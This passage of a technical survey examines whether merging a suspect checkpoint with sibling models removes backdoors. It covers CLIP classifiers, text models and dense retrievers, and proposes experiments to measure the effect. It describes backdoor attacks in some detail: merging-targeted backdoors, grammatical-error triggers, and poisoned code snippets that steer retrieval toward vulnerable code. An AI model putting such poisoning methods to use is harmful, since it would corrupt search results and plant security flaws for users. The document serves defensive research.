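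The CLIP encoder in the main tests represents each image as a vector of 512 numbers. The defender first looks for 16 directions in this 512-dimensional space that carry little information about the correct label, on the theory that a trigger can act there without disturbing ordinary predictions. The defender then learns a substitute for the unknown trigger, a small addition to the input that moves the merged model's features strongly along those 16 directions, by a similar amount for every image. The addition should hardly change the base model's features along the remaining directions.

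The defender then trains the extra parent, starting from the base model, to label the photographs correctly with and without the addition. During this training, small changes to the addition make it as harmful as possible. The training also covers blends of the extra parent and the suspect merge, since the user will deploy a blend. Instead of building each one, it mixes the two models' features, which is a good approximation if features change linearly along the line between the models. The last step is a weighted average:

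$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}}+\alpha\,\tau_{\text{extra}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{merged}}$ and $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ are the task vectors of the suspect merge and the extra parent. Against BadMerging, $\alpha$ was 0.5.

The main test merged models for six tasks. The attacker supplied the CIFAR-100 model and wanted the merged model to label car images containing the trigger as one particular make. The table compares the new repair with subtracting a stand-in vector and with three other defences. SAU trains the merged model on adversarially altered images. SAM and PAM train it so that small changes to its weights do little harm, and in this test they used the trigger substitute from the new repair's first stage. In the last column, the attacker knew how the new repair works and adapted the backdoor to it.

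| Repair | ASR | Average accuracy | ASR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 99.96% |
| Stand-in subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 80.1% |
| SAU | 63.0% | 47.0% | 99.2% |
| SAM | 10.0% | 40.6% | 32.3% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | 0.5% | 58.7% | 2.4% |

The 0.5% is more impressive than it looks because the trigger already worked on a clean model. The car classifier with no backdoor assigned the attacker's label to 79.3% of triggered images. A repair that removed only the backdoor vector could have left most of that effect in place, but this one apparently also corrected the weakness in the base model.

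Averaging with another model also dilutes the backdoor, but this explains only part of the result. When Zhu and colleagues left out the training on blends, the ASR was still 39.9%. The full method reduced it to 1.1% in that experiment, with accuracy three points lower.

The repair held up under several changes to the test. The ASR was about 1% after merging with the plain mean or TIES, and 0.9% with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. With two attackers in one merge, the ASR fell from 89.5% to 0.7% on cars and from 94.3% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10. The 9.8% is about as low as the ASR can be expected to go, since a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 alone had 10.6%. Against LoBAM, a LoRA-based attack also designed for merging, the repair reduced the ASR from 86.1% to 3.8%, about as well as SAM and PAM did.

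The five-point fall in average accuracy was uneven across tasks. Accuracy on pets and CIFAR-100 hardly changed, but it fell from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. A user who needs the model for either of the last two tasks might find the repaired version useless. The procedure took about 19 minutes and 11 GB of graphics memory.

The theory also has weaker support than the measurements. After training, the features changed linearly along the line between the two models only where $\alpha$ was roughly 0.6 to 1. The repair that reduced BadMerging to 0.5% used $\alpha=0.5$, which is outside that range. Every test merged CLIP models for different tasks, so it is unknown how the method would perform on text models or on the same-task merges that best suit a suspect checkpoint.

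### When no independent sibling exists

Some checkpoints have no usable siblings. The base model may be obscure, or the available fine-tunes may all come from one uploader. A user with some clean labelled examples can train a partner, as Chen and colleagues did. Another option is to use the base model itself as the partner, which means keeping a fraction $\rho$ of the suspect task vector:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}}=\theta_0+\rho\,\tau_1$$

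This shrinks the skill and the backdoor equally, because the base model doesn't have the skill. It can work only if the skill needs a smaller coefficient than the backdoor. In the earlier invented example, the skill needed a coefficient above 0.17 and the backdoor needed one above 0.4, so a coefficient of 0.3 would keep the skill and remove the backdoor. The real range of usable coefficients is probably narrower. A weaker skill provides less evidence for the correct answer on triggered inputs, so the backdoor can override it at a lower coefficient.

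Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Fine-mixing*, two years before the first tests of merging with siblings. Their method takes each weight at random from either the backdoored language model or the base model, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small set of clean examples to restore the skill. On average, the random choice gives the same weights as the formula. A second technique counters rare trigger words by resetting suspicious word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, to their original values. In tests on three sentiment tasks and two sentence-pair tasks, Fine-mixing outperformed the established repairs it was compared with.

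Fine-mixing fails if the base model carries the backdoor. It is also a doubtful choice against BadMerging, because mixing in base weights moves the model back towards the point where an inherent trigger is most effective. The final fine-tuning might counteract this, but Fine-mixing predates these attacks, so its original paper could not have tested this.

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) repairs a suspect image classifier by fusing it with a pruned copy of itself, so the method needs neither a sibling model nor any data. The team first trains a copy to do worse on random noise and records how much each neuron's weights change. The neurons that change most tend to be the ones that change when a model unlearns real poisoned examples, so the team prunes them. Pruning removes the backdoor but reduces ordinary accuracy. To recover that accuracy, the team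 matches the pruned copy's neurons to the original's by optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two sets with the least total mismatch, and then fuses the two networks.

In tests on three image datasets, the method succeeded against all seven attacks and did better than rival repairs that use data. In terms of task vectors, pruning creates a parent that has most of the skill and little of the backdoor, which is what a clean sibling would provide. But the pruned copy is not independent of the original, so any part of the backdoor that pruning misses is in both parents, and fusing them will not dilute it.

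## How embedding models are merged and what it does to retrieval

Several well-known embedding models are merges. Alibaba, Google, NVIDIA and Jina AI have all described merging models from their own training runs to improve accuracy. Their results show which merges leave a retriever working. A user needs to know this before merging a possibly backdoored retriever with related models.

### Developers who merge their own runs

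*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba trained a Qwen3 language model on about 150 million synthetic text pairs, then fine-tuned it on about 7 million labelled pairs and 12 million of the better synthetic ones. Alibaba then merged several checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, using spherical linear interpolation (SLERP). If those checkpoints came from a single run, they could all share a backdoor.

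The Qwen3 paper credits the idea to *Improving General Text Embedding Model* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024), which used a different kind of parent. Li, Nie and colleagues trained separate BERT models for retrieval and for semantic similarity (how close two texts are in meaning). A single model trained on both tasks did worse than the specialists on 13 of 16 Chinese tests and 12 of 25 English ones. Merging the specialists avoided this conflict. In a larger experiment, merging with automatically chosen coefficients raised the average score on MTEB, the standard collection of embedding tests, by 0.7 points. They also found that a task vector's length grows in proportion to the amount of training data, so a parent trained on far more data than the others has more influence on a plain mean, despite the equal coefficients.

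Google's EmbeddingGemma is a plain mean of models fine-tuned on different mixtures of data. Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, used an automated search to find mixtures that worked well, and the resulting models were good at different things. NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b is a plain mean of six checkpoints from runs with different data and training settings (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*). For NVIDIA's family of models that search images of document pages, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports weighted averages of eight models for the smallest and four for each of the other two.

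Jina AI used merging for jina-embeddings-v3. Wang and Martens (2025), in *Model Soup's Recipe for Embeddings*, tested two kinds of merge on a smaller model. One combined checkpoints from a single training run, and the other combined models trained for different tasks.

A newer method adapts bagging, which trains several models on random samples of the data and pools their predictions. In *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merge the models' weights instead, so that only one model has to run. Their best version merges five models trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data. To add new data later, they train another model on it plus a small sample of the old data, then merge that model with the existing one.

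### Do users merge strangers' embedding models?

There is little evidence that users routinely merge embedding checkpoints from public hubs. All the recipes above come from teams merging models they had trained themselves.

The one clear exception is *b1ade-embed*, by the Hub user w601sxs. In *Nice work!*, a discussion thread on the Hub, Tom Aarsen asked the uploader whether the model was a merge of existing models. The uploader replied that merging had worked quite well and that they were "surprised more people are not doing this". Neither named the parent models in the thread. About two months after its upload, the model had two likes. It was still a usable retriever, ranking 36th on a code-search leaderboard in Vera and colleagues' comparison of small models, two places above the widely used e5-large-v2.

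One hobbyist's merge doesn't show that merging embedding models is routine, and there appears to be no published count of merged embedding models on the Hub. The tools for it do exist. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) merged retrievers with MergeKit, which people also use to merge language models. It compared four merging rules and searched for the best coefficients, from 0 to 0.9, by measuring retrieval on clean queries. A user who copied this procedure with a suspect parent could give that parent the largest coefficient, because a backdoored retriever may do very well on clean queries.

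The developers' merges don't make a repair any less work for the user either. Someone who downloads llama-embed-nemotron-8b gets only the average of the six checkpoints, which counts as one parent in any further merge.

### Retrieval quality after a merge

Retrieval tests usually report nDCG@10, which measures how close to the top of the first ten results the relevant passages appear. For a query with one relevant passage at rank $r$, it is

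$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}\quad\text{if } r\le 10,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The table gives average retrieval scores, multiplied by 100, for merges whose developers also tested the parent models. Before that multiplication, a passage in first place scores 1 and one in third place scores 0.5. MMTEB is the multilingual version of MTEB. MIRACL tests search in several languages, mostly with questions, and NanoBEIR covers more conventional search.

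| Merge | Test | Best parent | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b: six runs | MMTEB | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| EmbeddingGemma: three data mixtures | MMTEB | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Jina: three checkpoints of one run | MIRACL | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Jina: question answering and retrieval | MIRACL | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Jina: question answering and retrieval | NanoBEIR | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Jina: the same two plus semantic similarity | MIRACL | 44.9 | 42.5 |
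| Jina: the same two plus semantic similarity | NanoBEIR | 53.6 | 53.1 |

For both NVIDIA and Google, merging models from separate training runs raised the score by about 1.5 points over the best parent. NVIDIA's six parents averaged 66.0, so its merged model scored about 2.7 points higher than the average parent. The merged page-image models scored 0.8% to 1.5% higher than their best parents. Merging checkpoints from a single run made almost no difference in Jina's test.

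Alibaba reports a larger benefit from merging its own checkpoints. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the average over all MMTEB tasks rose from 62.6 to 64.3. Most of those tasks are not retrieval, however. On the code benchmark, which contains only retrieval tasks, the score rose from 74.9 to 75.4. The unmerged model was also trained with a different method of balancing tasks, so merging may not account for the whole difference.

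The gains from bagging depend on model size. At 0.6 billion parameters, the five-way merge scored 53.3 on English retrieval, compared with 50.6 for one model trained on all the data, and 53.2 compared with 46.6 on a set of specialised searches in fields such as law and finance. At 4 billion parameters, the gains shrank to 0.6 and 1.0 points. The five-way merge also takes three times as much training. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of training equal by merging two models that had each seen half the data, the smaller model still gained 2.5 points on English retrieval, but the larger one lost 0.3.

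The choice between SLERP and the mean probably matters little. Kabane (2025), in *Evaluating Embedding Generalization*, credits SLERP for Qwen3's lead over EmbeddingGemma and llama-embed-nemotron-8b at grouping number sequences by type. But that test compared finished models with different bases and training data, on only 24 sequences. The bagging paper has a fairer comparison, in which the same four parents were merged separately with SLERP, task arithmetic and TIES. All three merges scored 57.2 on retrieval when each parent's weight was proportional to the size of its training set.

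### Merges that damage retrieval

The merging weights mattered far more. Those four parents had each learned a different kind of task, and only one had learned retrieval. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues weighted them equally, using the version of SLERP that handles more than two models, retrieval fell from 57.2 to 46.7. Jina's three-way merge failed less severely. It included a similarity model that scored only 17.8 on MIRACL, compared with 31.6 for the model it started from, and this lowered the merged model's score.

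Merging more specialised models worked even less well. When each of 31 models was trained on a different dataset, the merged model scored 23.4 on retrieval at 0.6 billion parameters and 32.7 at 4 billion, compared with 50.6 and 55.0 for ordinary joint training. The cause is probably the same dilution that weakens a backdoor.

A merging rule called Model Stock reduced retrieval to 4.8, which is useless for search. It averages the parents and then moves the result back towards the base model, keeping a fraction

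$$t=\frac{n\,c}{1+(n-1)\,c}$$

of the average task vector, where $n$ is the number of parents and $c$ the average cosine similarity between their task vectors. If four parents had a similarity of 0.05 (a made-up figure), $t$ would be 0.17. The base here was an ordinary language model that had never been trained to rank passages, so discarding most of the task vector would discard most of the ability to search.

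Teiletche, Macé and colleagues (2025), in *ModernVBERT*, report another failure, in a small model that searches images of document pages. They merged a checkpoint from before contrastive training with one from after it, trying the mean and three settings of SLERP. Even the best merge did worse at document retrieval than both parents. It kept much of the improvement in image classification and recovered some lost ability to match pictures with captions, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the drop in retrieval.

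These parents were successive stages of one training line. Merging them resembles repairing a backdoored checkpoint by merging it with its base model when no sibling is available, because both undo part of the later training. The ModernVBERT result is a reason to measure retrieval after trying that repair on a retriever. It also fits poorly with the linear account of merging, under which we would expect a score between those of the parents.

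The best models to merge with a backdoored retriever are therefore retrieval models trained from the same base. Similarity or classification models from that base may be easier to find, but merging with them can lower search quality by several points.

### What the parents must have in common

Embedding models, like any others, must share a base model to be merged, but several other settings must also match. The table compares three of the merged models already described.

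| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3, 300M |
| Pooling | last token | mean of all tokens | mean of all tokens |
| Numbers per vector | 4,096 | 4,096 | 768 |
| Added to the query | an instruction | an instruction | a task label |
| Added to the passage | nothing | nothing | a title field and a text label |

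The Qwen3 and NVIDIA models both produce vectors of 4,096 numbers, but averaging their weights wouldn't be useful because the models were built from different language models.

Two embedding models built from the same language model may still be too different to average, because developers often alter the language model before training it to embed text. Babakhin and colleagues changed Llama so that each token can draw on every other token in the input, instead of only on earlier ones. Vera and colleagues added two layers with random starting weights to Gemma 3. Their fine-tuning runs all started from one partly trained embedding model, so they could share those layers. If another team added its own random layers to Gemma 3, the units in those layers would be in a different order, and averaging the two sets of layers would fail for the same reason as averaging unrelated networks. Merging is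 therefore safest between models that start from the same embedding model.

The models must also use the same tokenizer. It splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, which selects a row in the model's first table of weights. If two tokenizers number the pieces differently, the merge averages the row for one piece with the row for another.

Pooling turns a text's token vectors into a single vector for the whole text. Of the 14 models that Kabane lists, some take the mean of the token vectors, some use the first token's vector and some use the last. These methods have no weights for a merging tool to compare, so it may not warn of a mismatch. A merge of a mean-pooling model with a last-token model would load and run normally, but neither pooling method would suit its weights. Documentation can omit the pooling method. In the thread about b1ade-embed, Aarsen asked for extra files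 so that software would not have to guess it.

Models with different vector sizes usually have layers of different shapes, which a merging tool will reject. Some models let users shorten the vectors afterwards. Users can cut EmbeddingGemma's vectors from 768 numbers to 512, 256 or 128, but must cut query and passage vectors to the same length.

Prefixes are easier to get wrong because they are plain text outside the weights. A model trained with an instruction before each query is tuned to queries that begin with one. If the parents used different prefixes, the merged model may not work well with any of them, and the user would have to try each on a set of test queries.

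### Rebuilding the index

A search system normally embeds its passages once, stores the vectors in an index, and embeds only the query at search time. Merging the model changes the vectors for passages as well as queries, so the owner has to embed the whole collection again.

The old vectors can be useless even if the merged model is just as good as the old one. Let $f$ be the old model and $g$ the merged one, and suppose that merging only rotates every vector by the same rotation $R$, so that $g(x)=R\,f(x)$. Then

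$$g(q)\cdot g(p)=f(q)\cdot f(p)\qquad\text{but}\qquad g(q)\cdot f(p)=\big(R\,f(q)\big)\cdot f(p)$$

If merging only rotates an embedding model's vectors, re-embedding both queries and passages leaves every ranking unchanged. Re-embedding only the queries makes their scores against the old passage vectors depend on the rotation, and those scores may be meaningless. Contrastive training compares vectors only within one model, so it does not force two models to orient their vectors the same way. Models fine-tuned from the same base probably differ by a small rotation, which could cause more trouble than a large one because search would get worse without obviously breaking.

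Measurements by Teiletche and colleagues give a rough idea of how long embedding a collection takes. On one H100 graphics processor, their small model took 0.2 milliseconds per query, and a model with 8.3 billion parameters took about 9 milliseconds. At those rates, embedding ten million texts would take about 33 minutes with the small model and 25 hours with the large one. The queries averaged 23 words, and passages are usually longer, so a real index would take more time. A user who wants to try several merges can start with a small sample of passages, as long as each candidate model re-embeds the sample.

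## Whether merging removes a backdoor from an embedding model

No one appears to have published an experiment that merges a backdoored text retriever with other models fine-tuned from the same base. Any answer therefore relies on studies of how retriever backdoors behave and on merging experiments with CLIP, an embedding model that researchers evaluated as a classifier.

### What a backdoor does to a ranking

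An attack on a retriever succeeds when one of the attacker's passages enters the first $k$ results, where $k$ is the number that the search system shows to a person or hands to a language model. Let $a$ be the attacker's passage and $g_k$ the $k$-th best genuine one. The attack on a query $q$ succeeds if

$$m_k(q)=s(q,a)-s(q,g_k)>0$$

A trigger changes the results only if it changes some passages' scores more than others. *Backdoor in the Loop* points out that raising every passage's score by the same amount would leave the results unchanged.

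In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammatical errors as the trigger. Their retriever was Dense Passage Retrieval, which has one encoder for questions and another for passages. In 20% of the training pairs, they put errors into both the question and its correct passage, so the retriever learned to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the search collection (0.048%) to represent the attacker's texts. The ASR in the table is the share of ungrammatical questions that retrieve at least one of these passages. The accuracy columns are for error-free questions.

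| Dataset | Correct passage in top 5, clean retriever | Correct passage in top 5, backdoored retriever | ASR, top 5 | ASR, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5% | 67.4% | 18.9% | 46.0% |
| WebQuestions | 59.5% | 59.7% | 12.5% | 35.3% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9% | 68.9% | 8.8% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% | 71.1% | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 33.5% | 34.1% | 52.2% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on error-free questions hardly changed, and those questions retrieved an attacker's passage in the top five at most 1.5% of the time. On three of the five datasets, the attack success rate (ASR) more than doubled when $k$ rose from 5 to 50.

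Developers often improve retrievers by training them with hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer. The results in the table come from a mixture of hard negatives and passages from other questions in the same training batch. When Long and colleagues used hard negatives alone, the backdoor became stronger, and the top-5 ASR on WebQuestions rose from 12.5% to 59.9%. Their explanation is that a batch contains other poisoned passages, and the contrastive loss pushes an ungrammatical question away from them. Hard negatives are nearly all clean, so nothing weakens the link between errors in a question and errors in a passage. A further test supports this explanation. In a smaller mixture, excluding the poisoned passages from the negatives raised the ASR from 10.3% to 50.1%. Training on hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easier to notice, because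 14.5% of error-free questions then brought up an attacker's passage.

Code assistants also use retrievers, to find examples for a language model to copy from. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) backdoored a retriever to link a common word in the request, such as "file", to a rare variable name in the code. They planted ten snippets with security flaws, less than 0.05% of the collection. One of the ten reached the top five for 37% to 51% of requests containing the word, depending on the word and on how much the attacker knew about the collection. Two older attacks with the same number of snippets stayed below 4%, which suggests that a clean retriever would also rarely rank the planted snippets that high, though the study does not report its rate. For other requests, the backdoored retriever gave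 slightly better results than the clean one. Between 29% and 41% of the code that GPT-4o wrote for requests containing the word had a vulnerability, compared with 18% without the attack.

An attacker doesn't need to add anything to the collection. *Backdoor in the Loop* made the word "author" trigger retrieval of an existing Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of questions with the trigger, every search returned the passage in the top three results. The original retriever never returned it for the same questions without the trigger.

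Unlike the rare strings used against classifiers, these triggers are words that people type without knowing they are triggers. An attacker who wants strangers to see a passage cannot rely on them to type "cf". The word "file" appears in 6.3% of the code requests that Li, Lin and colleagues used, and "author" appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions. Ordinary test queries may therefore contain the trigger, but an average score over all queries can hide the damage.

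### Defences other than merging

Li, Lin and colleagues tested three defences that look for poisoned examples. Activation clustering groups the vectors of code snippets and treats an unusual group as suspect. Spectral signatures looks for outliers among the same vectors. KillBadCode looks for words that seem out of place in code. Against the new attack, spectral signatures caught nothing, and the other two each caught between 55% and 75% of the poisoned samples. KillBadCode caught them by luck, since it flagged the same words in a clean collection. Deleting suspicious snippets also doesn't change the retriever's weights, and the attacker can publish more poisoned ones.

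Rewriting the query works better against triggers that are grammatical errors. When Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase ungrammatical questions, the top-5 attack success rate fell from 6.6% to 0.1%, as low as for error-free questions. But if the trigger is the word "author", a paraphrase of "Who is the author of this book?" may well keep it. Repairs to the weights have done poorly so far, as the fine-tuning and pruning results on E5 showed.

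### What the CLIP experiments can tell us

CLIP classifies a picture by finding the nearest class name, which is already a small search. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes image search in almost the same terms, except that the query is text, the collection contains images, and the search returns several results. The merging experiments on CIFAR-100 can therefore be read as searches over 100 class names with $k=1$. On that reading, merging has already removed a simple backdoor from an embedding model, since averaging ten models reduced the attack success rate of a fixed-patch trigger to roughly the clean-model level.

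A backdoor in an embedding model can also carry over from one use to another. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) planted 32 backdoors in a CLIP text encoder to control an image generator, then used the same encoder, unchanged, in a search engine for LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images. Changing one character in the query made the search engine return images close to the attacker's target descriptions. Search systems commonly use CLIP as a ready-made encoder, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026). A backdoor planted to attack classification could therefore end up in a search system.

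Retrievers are in one respect easier to merge than classifiers, because they have no final layer with a row of weights for each label. In classifiers with different labels, those layers do not correspond. Someone with a suspect retriever for legal documents could therefore merge it with siblings trained on medical or general search, provided that the other settings match. All of them have learned to put a query near its answer, so the argument from shared skills applies. Because the triggers are ordinary words or mistakes, the clean siblings have probably also learned where queries containing them belong. They could then contribute evidence for the right passages, as same-task siblings seemed to do for images.

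However, Pawlak and colleagues froze CLIP's text encoder, as is usual, so the class names had the same vectors in every sibling. Developers of text retrievers usually train both the query and passage encoders, so two siblings may arrange the same passages somewhat differently, which makes a prediction based on averaging their vectors less reliable. Several developers' merged retrievers search better than their parents, which suggests that these differences are usually small.

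Training both sides could also make some backdoors fade faster. Suppose the backdoor shifts the query's vector by $u$ and the passage's by $v$, and that both shifts shrink in proportion to the merging coefficient $\lambda$. With $q$ and $p$ as the clean vectors, a retriever that scores by dot product, as Dense Passage Retrieval does, gives

$$(q+\lambda u)\cdot(p+\lambda v)=q\cdot p+\lambda\,(u\cdot p+q\cdot v)+\lambda^2\,u\cdot v$$

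The last term is the part of the attack that needs both shifts. Averaging two models equally cuts it to a quarter. A backdoor that matches errors in the question with errors in the passage may depend heavily on this term. A backdoor that pulls every triggered query towards a fixed, existing passage can work by shifting the query alone, so it would fade only in proportion to $\lambda$.

Fang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, studied a setup closer to an actual search system, though they did no merging. They backdoored CLIP as the retriever for an image generator by training the text encoder and freezing the image encoder, the reverse of the merging studies. Repairing their retriever by merging would involve averaging only the text encoders. If the sibling models had kept the same image encoder, the owner could keep using the stored image vectors without rebuilding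 the index.

The largest gap is in how attacks are scored. Even Zhu and colleagues, in their 2026 repair, count an attack as successful only if the model assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class. If merging moves that class from first to second place among 100, the attack counts as defeated, although a search that returned five results would still include it. Anyone who has kept the merged CLIP models could easily check this by recording the target class's rank instead of only the top label.

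### A weaker pull can still reach the results

To fail, a retriever's backdoor has to fall below the $k$-th genuine result, not just out of first place, and that bar gets lower as $k$ grows. Some invented scores show the difference. Suppose the attacker's passage scores 0.30 for a triggered query in a clean retriever and 0.90 in the backdoored one, while the 5th genuine result scores 0.62 and the 50th scores 0.55. If scores change linearly with the coefficient, the attacker's passage gets

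$$s(\lambda)=0.30+0.60\lambda$$

A two-way mean gives 0.60, which is too low for the top 5 but high enough for the top 50. The repair therefore works for a chatbot that reads five passages but fails for a system that passes 50 to a second model for closer reading.

The example assumes that the trigger does not change the scores of genuine results. But a backdoor that moves the query towards the attacker's passage will often also move it away from the right answers. The last column of the table therefore assumes that genuine results score 0.20 lower in the backdoored retriever. Merging reduces this drop too.

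| Parents in the mean | Score of attacker's passage | Position if genuine scores stay the same | Position if the backdoor also lowers genuine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (no merge) | 0.90 | top 5 | top 5 |
| Two | 0.60 | top 50 | top 5 |
| Three | 0.50 | below the top 50 | top 50 |
| Four | 0.45 | below the top 50 | below the top 50 |

Three parents are enough in one case and four in the other. The number of passages the attacker plants also matters, because only one has to succeed. Suppose that after a three-way merge the attacker's passages score 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the 50th genuine result still scores 0.55. A single passage would outscore that result about 5% of the time. With 100 passages whose scores vary independently, at least one would nearly always do so. Li, Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect without merging. For the word "file", the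 top-5 ASR rose from 12% with one planted snippet to 50% with ten and 83% with a hundred.

These calculations suggest that averaging would weaken a retriever's backdoor much as it weakens a classifier's, but that the user should plan on more siblings, particularly if later stages of the system use results far down the list. Averaging may still help at large $k$. With ten parents, the attacker's passage in the example scores 0.36, far below the 50th result on either assumption.

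### Triggers that clean retrievers respond to

Grammatical errors are a diffuse trigger because they come in many forms and no single word marks them. Long and colleagues used 27 types. A clean retriever may also match ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical passages because their styles are similar. Long and colleagues' tests on Contriever, another retriever, include the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) as a baseline. The table gives the ASR for queries with errors.

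| Retriever | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| Backdoored | 3.2% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 35.5% |

An attacker's passage appeared in the clean retriever's top 25 results as often as in the backdoored retriever's top 5. A merged retriever with an ASR of 9% could therefore be fully repaired if the ASR was measured at $k = 25$, or not repaired at all if it was measured at $k = 5$.

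Chance accounts for part of the floor. If the attacker's passages made up 0.048% of this collection, as in the main experiment, 25 randomly chosen passages would include at least one of them about 1.2% of the time. The clean rate of 8.9% would then be about seven times the chance rate, and the excess would come from the retriever's own response to errors. Merging is unlikely to remove that response, since every sibling probably has it.

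The sibling models may reinforce the backdoor. Collections of web questions and forum replies contain plenty of mistakes in both queries and passages, and a retriever trained on them could learn a weak version of the same association without any attacker. Its change in weights would then overlap with the backdoor vector, so it would carry part of the backdoor itself. Nobody has measured whether this happens. The results on text classifiers give some reason for concern, because the two attacks that spread their trigger over word choices kept about 15% of their effect in a six-way merge, while rare-word triggers kept 4%.

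A diffuse backdoor might also survive merging for some types of error and not others. When Long and colleagues trained backdoors on single error types, the top-5 ASR was about 20% for wrong verb forms and for odd synonyms, but only 2% for wrong prepositions. An average over all 27 types could hide those that still work, so a test of a merged retriever should report each type separately.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

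The experiment needs a base retriever small enough to fine-tune many times, such as E5 or Contriever. The researchers would plant the backdoors themselves so that they know every trigger. Three backdoors would cover the cases above: a word that brings up one existing passage, a word in the query paired with a marker in planted passages, and grammatical errors in both queries and passages.

For each of the three backdoors, the researchers would train one suspect retriever and average it with one to eight siblings. In the first series all the siblings are clean, and in the second each has its own backdoor with a different trigger and target. In the third, some or all of the siblings share the suspect's backdoor, so the researchers can raise the number of carriers from one to nine and test the $k/n$ rule directly. This takes 43 fine-tuned models: eight clean ones, eight with separate backdoors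 and nine for each of the three shared backdoors. All should start from the same embedding model and use the same pooling and prefixes. Half of the clean siblings should be trained on the suspect's training data and half on other search data, because a real user would probably find siblings trained on other data.

After every merge the team would embed the passages again and record:

- the ASR at $k=1$, 5, 10, 50 and 100, together with the margin $m_k$, which shows how close a failed attack came;
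- the same figures for a merge of equally many clean models, with the same triggered queries and the same planted passages, as the floor;
- nDCG@10 on ordinary queries, for the merged model and for each parent;
- how often triggered queries find the correct passage, since a retriever that returns neither the attacker's passage nor the right one is still broken.

The parent models' scores matter because a user who has a clean sibling could switch to it instead of merging. Merging is worthwhile only if the merged model keeps something that the suspect model does better than the clean one.

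Testing on a smaller collection would take less compute. For some of their tests, Long and colleagues cut the collection to 210,000 passages and the attacker's passages to 100. The top-5 ASR on WebQuestions was 6.6% with the smaller collection and 12.5% with the full one. A sample can therefore help to choose between merges, but the final figures should come from the full collection.

If it takes more siblings to bring the ASR at $k=50$ down to the floor than the ASR at $k=5$, the ranking argument is right, and users can tell from the gap how many siblings to look for. If a two-way mean reduces the grammar backdoor's margin above the clean level to about a quarter, and the fixed-passage backdoor's to a half, the attack depends on both encoders as expected from the formula. If siblings trained on other data work as well as those trained on the suspect model's data, merge partners will be much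 easier to find.

### Testing a merge with a known backdoor

Someone who suspects a retriever is backdoored but doesn't know the trigger cannot test whether merging removes the real backdoor, but can run a small test with a stand-in. The user fine-tunes a copy of the suspect checkpoint so that a made-up word in the query retrieves one arbitrary passage. After confirming that this works, the user merges the copy with the intended siblings, re-embeds a sample of passages, and measures how far the chosen passage has dropped in the ranking. The user then discards the copy and makes the real merge from the original download, using the same siblings and coefficients.

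The test produces a curve showing the coefficient at which a simple backdoor drops out of the top 5 and the top 50 for this model, these siblings and this collection. It can reveal that one sibling is too few, or that a merging tool has given the suspect model more weight than intended. The user can also plant the same stand-in in several siblings to find out how many backdoored models the merge could tolerate. Testing stand-ins of different strengths and types, including a diffuse one, would give a range of results.

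A poor result is more useful than a good one, because if even an ordinary, hastily made backdoor survives the merge, the user has good reason to add siblings before trusting the merge. A good result shows only that the merge weakens backdoors like the stand-in. The attacker's backdoor may be stronger, designed to survive merging, or based on a weakness in the base model. The test also cannot show that the download was backdoored, or detect whether the siblings share the suspect's backdoor, because the user decides which models carry the stand-in.

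*Backdoor in the Loop* shows that removing a stand-in backdoor can leave the original intact. The researchers tried to repair the E5 retriever by planting a second backdoor and training the model to forget it, hoping that the original would go too. In one version, the retriever picked the second backdoor's target passage on all 512 training examples after planting and on none after removal. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several passages to answer, answers to questions with the original trigger still scored only 26.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 28.1 before the repair. Untriggered questions scored 56.0.

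Experiments on language models have been more encouraging. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same procedure for text generators because different backdoors may share some internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to forget one backdoor could remove several others, and that this effect grew quickly as the trigger appeared in more of the removal data. Whether removal of a stand-in predicts removal of another backdoor evidently depends on the model and the method.

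The test may work better with merging than with unlearning. Unlearning targets the stand-in's own trigger, so it is bound to weaken the stand-in most. A plain mean multiplies everything peculiar to the suspect checkpoint by the same factor, including both the stand-in and the unknown backdoor. The two can still have different crossing points, and the weights may encode a stand-in added after training differently from a backdoor learned along with the task. The experiment with planted backdoors could also add a stand-in to each suspect retriever and measure how well its decline predicts that of the first backdoor.
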